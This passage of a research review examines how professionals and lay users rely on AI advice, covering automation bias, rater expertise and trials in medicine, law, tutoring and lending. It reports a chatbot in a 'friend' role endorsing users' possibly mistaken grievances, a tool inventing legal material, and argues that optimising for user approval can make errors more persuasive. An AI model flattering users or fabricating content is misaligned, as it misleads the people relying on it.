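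A fall of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how much higher people rate their concern for emergencies than for other cases. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies four points higher on average. With the best predictions, the difference would grow to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. A fall of 96% would leave a difference of 0.2 points, and a fall of 120% would mean that nurses rated emergencies 0.8 points lower than other cases.

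The misleading predictions included cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Although the nurses and the AI had different weaknesses, they did not compensate for each other, because the AI's mistakes cancelled the nurses' strengths. Highlighting the relevant vital signs alongside the prediction did not significantly change the results. The researchers say that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and that laziness does not explain this.

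A dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified nurses resist bad predictions better than students do. A study using the same method could test this if it recruited enough of both. It would also show whether experts protect patients from all bad advice or only from obviously wrong advice, which a single value of r cannot show. Testing people with deliberately bad advice is sensible, even though the method's inventors are developing software for it and have an interest in its adoption.

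### When people rate the AI's answers

Developers also ask people to rate AI output without making a decision based on it. Expertise affects which problems these raters notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional support using about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model replied either in its default manner, as a close friend, or as a therapist.

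The researchers distinguished between soothing the person, offering another view of the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend endorsed the person's account more often than the therapist and offered fewer alternative views. Endorsement may be right when someone has been wronged, but it can also reinforce a mistaken grievance.

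The study then compared 94 lay raters with two clinically trained ones. About three lay raters assessed each reply, using a simplified version of the trained raters' checklist. Both trained raters identified a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters also identified it in 18 of them (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters detected 86% of instances of soothing. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

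The trained raters are an imperfect standard. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 60% figure therefore covers only the clearer instances, and lay raters might do worse on subtle ones, where experts disagree. The raters were also judging replies to strangers, and the study did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

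*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts and crowdworkers rated 200 supportive conversations. Both groups used 21 measures, such as how far a reply validated someone's emotions, from four existing or new rating schemes. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58, while crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33.

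Some disagreements were about whether a reply was supportive at all. In one conversation, the supporter answered a person's troubles by saying that everyone wishes things were different. Experts considered this dismissive because it treated the problem as something everybody has, but one crowdworker said it validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. Experts never disagreed with one another in this way. An hour of training did not close the gap for crowdworkers using one of the schemes.

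The experts were not clearly right about everything, though. In one set of conversations, the people seeking support had rated how understood and cared for they felt. The crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine measures (median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings. Still, the person who received a reply has better evidence of whether it made them feel heard than an expert reading the transcript.

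### Why user approval is a weak measure of safety

People without training in a field can judge whether advice is clear, kind or easy to follow, but judging whether it is safe takes much of the expertise that the task requires. Users with that expertise would often not need the advice. User approval is therefore least informative about safety in high-risk tasks with lay users, where developers most need to know about mistakes.

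Given the detection rates in the emotional support study, approval ratings could hide much of the difference between two systems. Suppose that 10% of one system's replies endorse a mistaken grievance, and 30% of another's do. If lay raters flag 60% of these replies and wrongly flag 14% of the others, they will flag 19% of the first system's replies and 28% of the second's. The second system has three times as many bad replies, but raters flag its replies only about one and a half times as often. This example assumes that raters have a checklist, whereas ordinary users just say whether they found a reply helpful.

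Users also rate advice with the same judgement that led them to accept it. When the advice is wrong, a lay user with an r of 0.10 ends up wrong nine times in ten, usually because they believed it. They will probably rate that advice as highly as good advice until something goes wrong. In medicine or law, that may take months, and the user may never trace the harm back to the chatbot. A developer that trains a system to earn high ratings could therefore make its mistakes more persuasive but no less frequent.

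Some evidence supports this concern. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, people who initially trusted AI more were more confident in their finished work (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. In the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals, people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the kind of explanation they preferred.

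Replacing lay raters with experts helps only partly, because experts' ratings of advice can differ from how they use it. Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from an AI, and recognised wrong advice as poor more clearly than the other physicians did. But the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. A hospital that only surveyed these radiologists might conclude from their ratings that they were sceptical enough to use AI advice safely.

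A better measure is how often users' final decisions are wrong in cases where experts have established the right answer. User ratings can still show whether people understand the advice and would use it. Where no single right answer exists, as in emotional support, developers could ask trained raters to look for specific harmful behaviours. Language models may make this cheaper. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a model's median agreement with experts was 0.60, almost twice the crowdworkers'. Such models might miss the same problems as the system under test, so experts would still need to check a sample.

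### Where expertise protected people and where it did not

Three of the experiments give both k and r for people with different amounts of training.

| Task | r, less trained | r, more trained | k, less trained | k, more trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging tutors' praise (non-tutors, tutors) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays (other physicians, radiologists) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
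| Mammograms (least and most experienced radiologists) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In all three experiments, people with more training were right more often after wrong advice than people with less, but never more than about half the time. Only the tutors did worse than less trained people after right advice, and they had no advantage on their task without AI. Their training may have given them confidence in their own judgement without making it more accurate. The radiologists could reject advice for better reasons because they knew more about X-rays than the other physicians did.

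Expertise protected people best in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, very experienced readers did not change their ratings at all. Moderately experienced readers were affected less than inexperienced ones, and the share of these scans they rated as unremarkable fell from 60% to 47%. The AI's mark showed readers exactly where to look, and an expert could see that a harmless feature of the artery had caused it. But each group had only three readers.

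Expertise protected people much less when they had to find the mistake themselves. The data analysis had a flaw in how the agent built its measure, but its results looked excellent. On the hardest chest X-rays, the disease was in places that doctors often overlook. The faulty skin classifier misled experts too, perhaps because they had come to trust it after its earlier advice. In these cases, experts may have had the knowledge to reject the advice, but nothing prompted them to use it. A tool that shows which part of the image or which assumption its answer depends on might help experts more than one that gives reasons for the answer.

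In the table, using less trained people as stand-ins for experts would underestimate r by 9 to 26 percentage points. A study with less trained participants might therefore give a cautious estimate of how often experts catch mistakes, though the data-analysis and skin experiments suggest that the gap is sometimes small. Estimates of k would err in both directions, from 15 points too low on chest X-rays to 7 points too high for the tutors, so a hospital could not use such a study to predict how much good advice its specialists will reject.

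The medical experiments cannot show how much safer a tool would look if experts tested it instead of lay users, because nearly all of their "less expert" participants were doctors, nurses or students of those professions. A patient at home would probably have a lower r than any of them.

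## Trials with professionals at work in medicine, law, education and finance

In the experiments described so far, nobody's health or liberty depended on the answers. A workplace trial tests a tool while professionals use it with their own patients, pupils or clients. The professionals are often short of time and may have to answer for a mistake in court or to a regulator. They see the usual mix of cases, so the AI's errors are about as rare as in ordinary use. Researchers can also find out what happened to the client afterwards, such as whether a patient got better, while a laboratory experiment can show only whether the doctor chose the right diagnosis.

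Serious harm is rare in most professional work, so these trials have to be large. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenyan clinics designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% of patients to 1%. The researchers aimed for 9,000 patients, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take nearly five times as many. Simulations based on the results suggested that detecting a modest change in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Staff also had to phone patients 3 and 14 days after each visit, and at least two physicians reviewed each reported problem.

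Many studies therefore measure outcomes they can observe sooner, such as errors in clinicians' notes, but a tool can improve notes without improving patients' health. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that common measures, including trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task, often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians.

### Breast screening in Sweden

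The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening took place at four Swedish sites. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The table combines their percentages with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

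| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are often more aggressive, so their number is a better test of a screening programme than the number it detects. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that standard.

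The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, probably overstates the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Unless the AI group started with more cancer, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced in that time. Finding some of them early may have helped the women, but others might never have caused harm and would not have needed treatment. Excluding the AI group's 65 additional cancers (76 minus 11) leaves 273 of 355 found at screening, or about 77%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment.

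All the radiologists had moderate to high experience, so the trial did not test letting trainees read the low-risk mammograms alone. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. It compared whole procedures, so it does not show how often a radiologist corrected the AI.

### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete an internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It analyses the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may overrule. The AI checks the officer's decisions, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

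In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at Penda, which had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had access rated the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. These figures imply that roughly a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

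In the first month, visits with AI ended with an unresolved red warning only slightly less often than visits in which the tool ran silently. Unresolved warnings became much less common, and the effect on errors grew, after Penda had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes after a warning could appear to give better care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

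Agweyu and colleagues measured how an almost identical tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI group but only 401 of the others.

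A panel reviewed 2,000 visits and again rated the clinicians' decisions more highly with AI. The odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. These better decisions may not have changed outcomes much because many common illnesses clear up under any reasonable treatment. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the group without AI may have used the tool recently. In the first study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the warnings. If they kept this habit without the tool, the two groups would have been more alike.

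The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The panel judged their response justified in only 284 cases. Just 82 warnings were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice. Underreliance was therefore far more common than overreliance in these clinics. In the formula's terms, improving k would have prevented more poor decisions than improving r.

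### A chatbot that interviews patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which earlier studies had tried only on simulated patients. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an appointment. AMIE gave them possible diagnoses, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

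The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, though on three occasions they clarified or corrected something. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

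The study is weaker evidence that AMIE matches clinicians than these ratings suggest. Most clinicians could read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so their own diagnoses may have drawn on it. For 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English, and participants needed a computer. It also had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care.

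The supervisor's only task was to watch for problems, which makes errors easier to catch than during a busy appointment. A clinic that had a physician watch every conversation would save little labour, so a larger trial would have to test lighter supervision.

### Legal work and tutoring

Two trials of AI in legal work recruited law students, who have legal training but no clients of their own. The earlier one, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Daniel Schwarcz and co-authors, found better results with two newer tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from two universities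 each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two without AI and two with each tool, in a random arrangement.

o1-preview and Vincent both significantly improved the quality of students' work. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but included some invented material. Students using Vincent, which links its answers to sources, included about as much invented material as students without AI. Linking answers to sources may therefore help partly trained users avoid errors, perhaps because they can check the sources.

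The tasks were realistic, but no real case depended on the results. A practising lawyer might check citations more carefully, because a court can punish a false one, or less carefully when working late before a deadline. The results are also weak evidence about judges, who choose between opposing arguments instead of drafting one.

In education, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomised trial, with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, of a tool that suggests what a tutor might say next in a live session. Pupils whose tutors had access to the tool, whether or not the tutors used it, were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained most, at 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. Tutors reported that some suggestions did not suit the pupil's grade level.

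The larger gain for lower-rated tutors fits Autor's hope that AI can help less expert workers do more demanding work, but the researchers roughly estimated that a full year's effect on a standard test would be only 0.024 standard deviations, far below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The trial is also weak evidence about high-risk decisions in education, such as admissions, because a tutor can correct a poor hint in the next message and an admissions officer usually has no similar chance to correct a mistake.

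### Lending and bail

Unlike a hospital, which can follow up all its patients, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. This makes it hard to judge loan officers who can override a credit model. Suppose the model would refuse 100 applicants, an officer approves 20 of them anyway, and three default. The 15% default rate doesn't show whether the officer chose well, because nobody knows how many of the other 80 would have defaulted. If the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, there is no repayment record.

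A field trial can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which officers may override the model and then comparing each group's total profit. Turning away a good borrower then lowers the group's total. The full results are not available until borrowers repay or default, and by then the lender may have replaced the model. Profit also leaves out some of the harm to borrowers who take on debt they cannot afford, so a trial concerned with task risk would have to follow borrowers too.

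Bail decisions have the same gap for defendants who stay in jail. In a trial that gave a risk estimate to some judges and not others, counting only new arrests would make whichever group of judges jailed more people look better. Researchers would also have to count the days defendants spent in jail.

### Whether professionals catch the AI's errors

Keeping a professional in charge makes a system safer only if that person notices its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

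Doctors with the altered suggestions gave the right leading diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right on only about 62% of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong suggestions probably did even worse. The training did not fully protect the doctors, and the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The doctors were also working on written cases, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than they would expect at work.

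Doctors may find it even harder to notice what an AI has left out because, unlike a wrong mark, an omission gives them nothing to question. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. In the Swedish trial, where AI errors occurred at their natural rate, cancers found between screenings did not become more common, so any such misses did not outweigh the benefits.

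Some model failures can't be detected by looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers evaluated it. In their test on 38,455 hospital stays, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could correctly dismiss many false alerts without learning how many patients the model had missed. To find the missed cases, a hospital has to compare the model's output with the outcomes of all its patients, including those who triggered no alert.

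The same review describes a widely used type of algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have detected this either, because the score accurately predicted cost.

### Whether professionals lose skill

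A professional who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, and so worse at checking its output. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using such a tool raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

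Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres working without the AI tool after it had come into routine use. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. In a later Norwegian trial of the same question, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

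| Examinations without AI | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after exposure to AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means detection fell. The Polish researchers think the change in behaviour is real. They told The Hospitalist that it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their explanation, reported in Scientific American, is that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused.

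The fall in detection has several other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the heavier workload may have lowered detection. The patients or the season may also have differed. The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which regression to the mean would produce even if nobody had lost any skill. The researchers cannot rule these explanations out because they compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never used AI.

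The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, its interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. It also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest growths. In the randomised trial, AI mainly helped find adenomas under 10 mm. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI (39.5%), but after adjustment, most of that gain disappeared once they stopped.

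Learning with AI may affect skills differently from adopting it in mid-career. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, though the study followed only six doctors. In a randomised trial with about 100 law students, described in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, using AI early in a task did not reduce later understanding of the legal principles. Neither study covers years of relying on AI. Employers could check for gradual loss of skill by having professionals do some cases without AI and comparing the results over time, with enough cases per person to distinguish a real decline from ordinary variation.

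### AI alone compared with a professional using AI

Requiring a professional to approve the AI's output can also make decisions worse, if the professional rejects more right answers than wrong ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only six cases and did not test why the physicians failed to benefit, but its result agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person tends to reduce accuracy when the AI is better than the person.

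Models have improved greatly since then. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone could soon give better care than physicians with AI, and could be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 16% of a subset of 302. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

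For diagnosis from written cases, the evidence now favours AI alone over a physician who can freely overrule it. Most of that evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and co-authors acknowledge. In one of their examples, the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four authors also have financial interests in AI companies. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

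Their example with real patients is a 2023 trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients whose insulin doses were adjusted by a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care by physicians. The trial had no group of physicians using the same AI, so it can't show whether a physician's involvement would have made the results worse. The Swedish and Kenyan trials compared professionals with and without AI, but had no group in which the AI decided alone.

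Professionals may contribute more when they revise the AI's work than when they accept or reject its answer. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) compared explanations of end-of-life care written for simulated intensive care cases. Raters preferred physician-revised AI drafts to explanations written by the AI alone or by physicians alone, for both medical validity and empathy. However, none of the raters were certified intensive care specialists, and high ratings for an explanation don't show that the decision it explains is right.

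As in the earlier worked examples, whether review helps depends on how many right answers it makes wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A trial could settle this for a particular task by comparing physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI with a physician on call, and recording both the number of mistakes and the harm from each. Such a trial would be easiest to justify for tasks where a wrong decision can be caught and reversed quickly, such as adjusting a dose with frequent blood tests.

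## Trials with members of the public on high-stakes questions

The professionals in the workplace trials had usually examined the patient or read the file themselves. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain or an eviction notice must choose which facts to mention, judge the answer and act on it, usually with nobody checking. Lay users therefore affect both whether the advice is right (*a* in the earlier formula) and what happens after they receive it.

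### Chatbots for people deciding whether to see a doctor

The most detailed trial is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

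The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

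| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

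People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

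### Where the right answers were lost

Much of the loss happened while participants were describing the problem. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but in conversation they did so only about 69% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not mention the pain's location, severity or frequency.

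Two participants given the headache scenario, which described bleeding around the brain, sent GPT-4o almost the same message. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The participant who left out the sudden onset was only partly at fault, since a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

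A larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, so at least about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were right. Participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions, so they had little ability to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

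Some participants handled the models' mistakes well. One steered Llama 3 back to the right problem after it misread the symptoms, and another seems to have held back details to test its suggestions. Others relied on weaker evidence, such as the AI seeming "pretty confident".

The fall in accuracy at identifying conditions, from 94.9% to under 34.5%, probably overstates the danger to patients. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to match. Choosing the right level of care also matters more for safety than naming the condition, because a patient who reaches the right service can get a diagnosis there. Accuracy on level of care fell from 56.3% to under 44.2%, and the models were often wrong even with the full scenario.

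### Exams and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, which cost far less than a trial. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

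A second cheap method replaces the participant with another language model. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each chatbot about each scenario, for 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, considerably better than people did. Their results were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

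Simulated patients were no better at predicting which scenarios real participants would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing care, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A developer who used simulated patients in place of real participants would have overestimated the chatbots' safety and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

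*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of this kind start after much of the diagnostic work is done, because whoever wrote the case has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. In ordinary medicine, the doctor does this by questioning the patient. To show how much questioning achieves, the paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis.

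### Whether the result holds for newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now far behind the best ones, so the trial's percentages are a poor guide to how well people would do with a current chatbot. The participants came from Prolific, earned £2.25 each and were not ill. Like the target users, they lacked training, but someone with real symptoms can feel where it hurts and may be too frightened or unwell to read the answer carefully.

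No published trial appears to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. The closest is a Chinese trial listed by Syfrah (2025). It randomly assigned 6,360 lay people to use DeepSeek or a search engine on one of 48 short cases. Participants gave their own answer first, so the trial can measure how often each tool improved or worsened a decision. Data collection ended in July 2025, but the results do not appear to be public.

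A co-author of the British trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Tests without users give this view some support. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, particularly in high-risk cases.

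In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether 11 models ask for missing information. They revealed each patient's story in stages and classified each reply as recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care, or as asking for more details. When asking was the right step, the models asked only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on what to do.

That figure may understate how often the models ask questions, because each reply counted as only one kind of action. In one example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care tips and a long list of emergency signs, then ended with several sensible questions. A user with enough patience would answer them, but Hua and colleagues point out that someone who is dizzy may not find the next step in such a long reply.

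### Chatbots that interview the user

A system that questions users could recover some of the facts they leave out. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this with a research chatbot that Google offered to American users of its Fitbit app. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions with different instructions:

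- One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do.
- Two versions asked for what doctors learn to ask about, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. One used fixed questions and the other could skip irrelevant ones.
- Two versions chose their own questions. One gave possible diagnoses after every message and the other only at the end.

The researchers counted the system as right if its list of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the version the user led. The two based on doctors' questions were right 78% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Getting the user to say more may therefore matter more than following a medical script.

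The random assignment makes this good evidence that interviewing raises a. Its one weak point is that only about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled finished a conversation. If the longer interviews drove away people with vague complaints, the interviewing versions would have been left with easier cases.

The study also compared the system with clinicians on 517 conversations. For each conversation, two clinicians read the transcript and each wrote a list of diagnoses. Another clinician assessed their lists and the system's without knowing who had written which. The system's odds of including the reported diagnosis were about 2.6 times the clinicians', and its list ranked first in more than half of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The system and the clinicians did about equally well when the clinicians felt confident, so the system's advantage came from conversations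 that left them unsure.

This comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions or see the patient. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, since the system also did better on the conversations with the most complete information. That answers the objection about missing facts, but clinicians also learn things from examining a patient that no transcript contains.

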